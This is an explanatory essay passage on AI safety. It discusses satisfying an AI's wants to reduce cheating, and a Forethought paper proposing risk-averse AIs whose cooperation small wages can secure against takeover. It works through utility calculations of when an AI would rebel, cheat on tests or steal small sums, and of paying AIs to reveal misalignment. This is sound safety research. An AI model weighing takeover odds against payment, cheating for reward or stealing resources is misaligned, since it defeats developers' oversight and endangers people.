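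A satisfied AI might also make less effort, because a wish for reward may be what keeps it working after its program has failed the tests for the tenth time. Redwood Research thinks further training could restore the effort, but the same training might teach the AI to want more than it is given, which would undo the arrangement. But an AI that no longer needs to worry about its score might also put more care into work that nobody can easily check, if it has some wish to be helpful.

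Finally, satisfying an AI removes some of the warnings that make impatience less dangerous. An AI that gets high scores anyway has less reason to cheat, so its developers lose natural examples of misconduct that could have persuaded others of the risk or helped researchers develop better safeguards. Developers might also become complacent and dismiss strange behaviour as a harmless want they can satisfy. The essay treats the lost evidence as a significant disadvantage, but a smaller one than the benefit. That seems right if the AI's wants really are easy to satisfy, but if they aren't, rewarding it could hide the problem while its chances of a successful takeover improve.

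### Making the AI dislike gambles

Developers might be able to make small payments attractive even to an AI with large ambitions. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, suggests training AIs to value each additional dollar's worth of resources less than the one before. Such an AI would take a certain $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing.

The paper contrasts this with an AI that values all resources equally and thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. Developers would have to offer such an AI more than half the universe to keep it from trying. They might be unable to make such a large promise credible, and if they kept the promise, the AI might soon be able to seize the rest.

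Forethought recommends a form of risk aversion in which the AI's willingness to gamble doesn't change as it grows richer. In its main example, resources worth w dollars have a value to the AI of

1 − e^(−0.01w)

This comes to 0.63 for $100, 0.98 for $394 and almost exactly 1 for the universe. Suppose a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and leaves the AI with nothing if it fails, and the AI thinks there is only a 51% chance that the developers will keep their promise. Rebelling is worth 0.5. An offer of $394 is worth 0.51 × 0.98, which is very slightly more, so the AI cooperates. If the rebellion had the 30% chance of success used in the strike-or-wait model, and the AI trusted the developers just as much, about $89 would be enough.

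The AI doesn't need the whole sum at once. If it discounts future payments at 10% a year, a wage of about 10 cents a day is worth $394 to it today. A more impatient AI needs a higher wage, because later payments count for less. At a yearly discount factor of 0.6, it would need about 55 cents a day, which is still trivial. The wage is what keeps such an AI cooperative. Its impatience would do little to stop it from rebelling, because a year's delay would only reduce the value of getting the universe to that of getting 60% of it now, which this AI values about as much as the whole.

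The AI's attitude to risk doesn't have to match the formula closely. If the 0.01 were 10,000 times smaller, the necessary offer would rise to about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day. Forethought points out that a superintelligent AI's daily work would be worth much more than that. Too much risk aversion, however, could lead an AI to steal small sums. An AI might have to choose between cooperating for a 51% chance of $394 and trying to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. With the original formula, it cooperates. If the 0.01 were 1, it would steal, because $10 would be worth almost as much to it as $394 and the theft is nearly certain to succeed.

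No payment works if the AI thinks a rebellion is more likely to succeed than the developers are to pay. That will probably be true of extremely powerful AIs. Forethought argues that weaker AIs will come first, or that the same AI will be less confident earlier in its training, when any opportunity to take over might be a test. Developers could then pay these AIs to reveal that they are misaligned or to help with safety research. An impatient AI would also be tempted to strike at poor odds during this period, so payment suits this danger well. An AI that expects to be replaced soon would have to receive the money before then, or believe that the developers would spend it on the AI's goals afterwards.

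The larger uncertainty is whether training can produce this attitude at all. Forethought is cautiously optimistic, because a wide range of attitudes would be sufficient and because developers can easily reward an AI correctly for choosing a safe option over a gamble. But an AI could learn in training to choose a sure $40 over a coin toss for a larger sum without applying the same caution to a chance of ruling the universe, and developers can't safely test it by offering it that chance. The paper suggests that companies begin by measuring how risk-averse their present AIs are.
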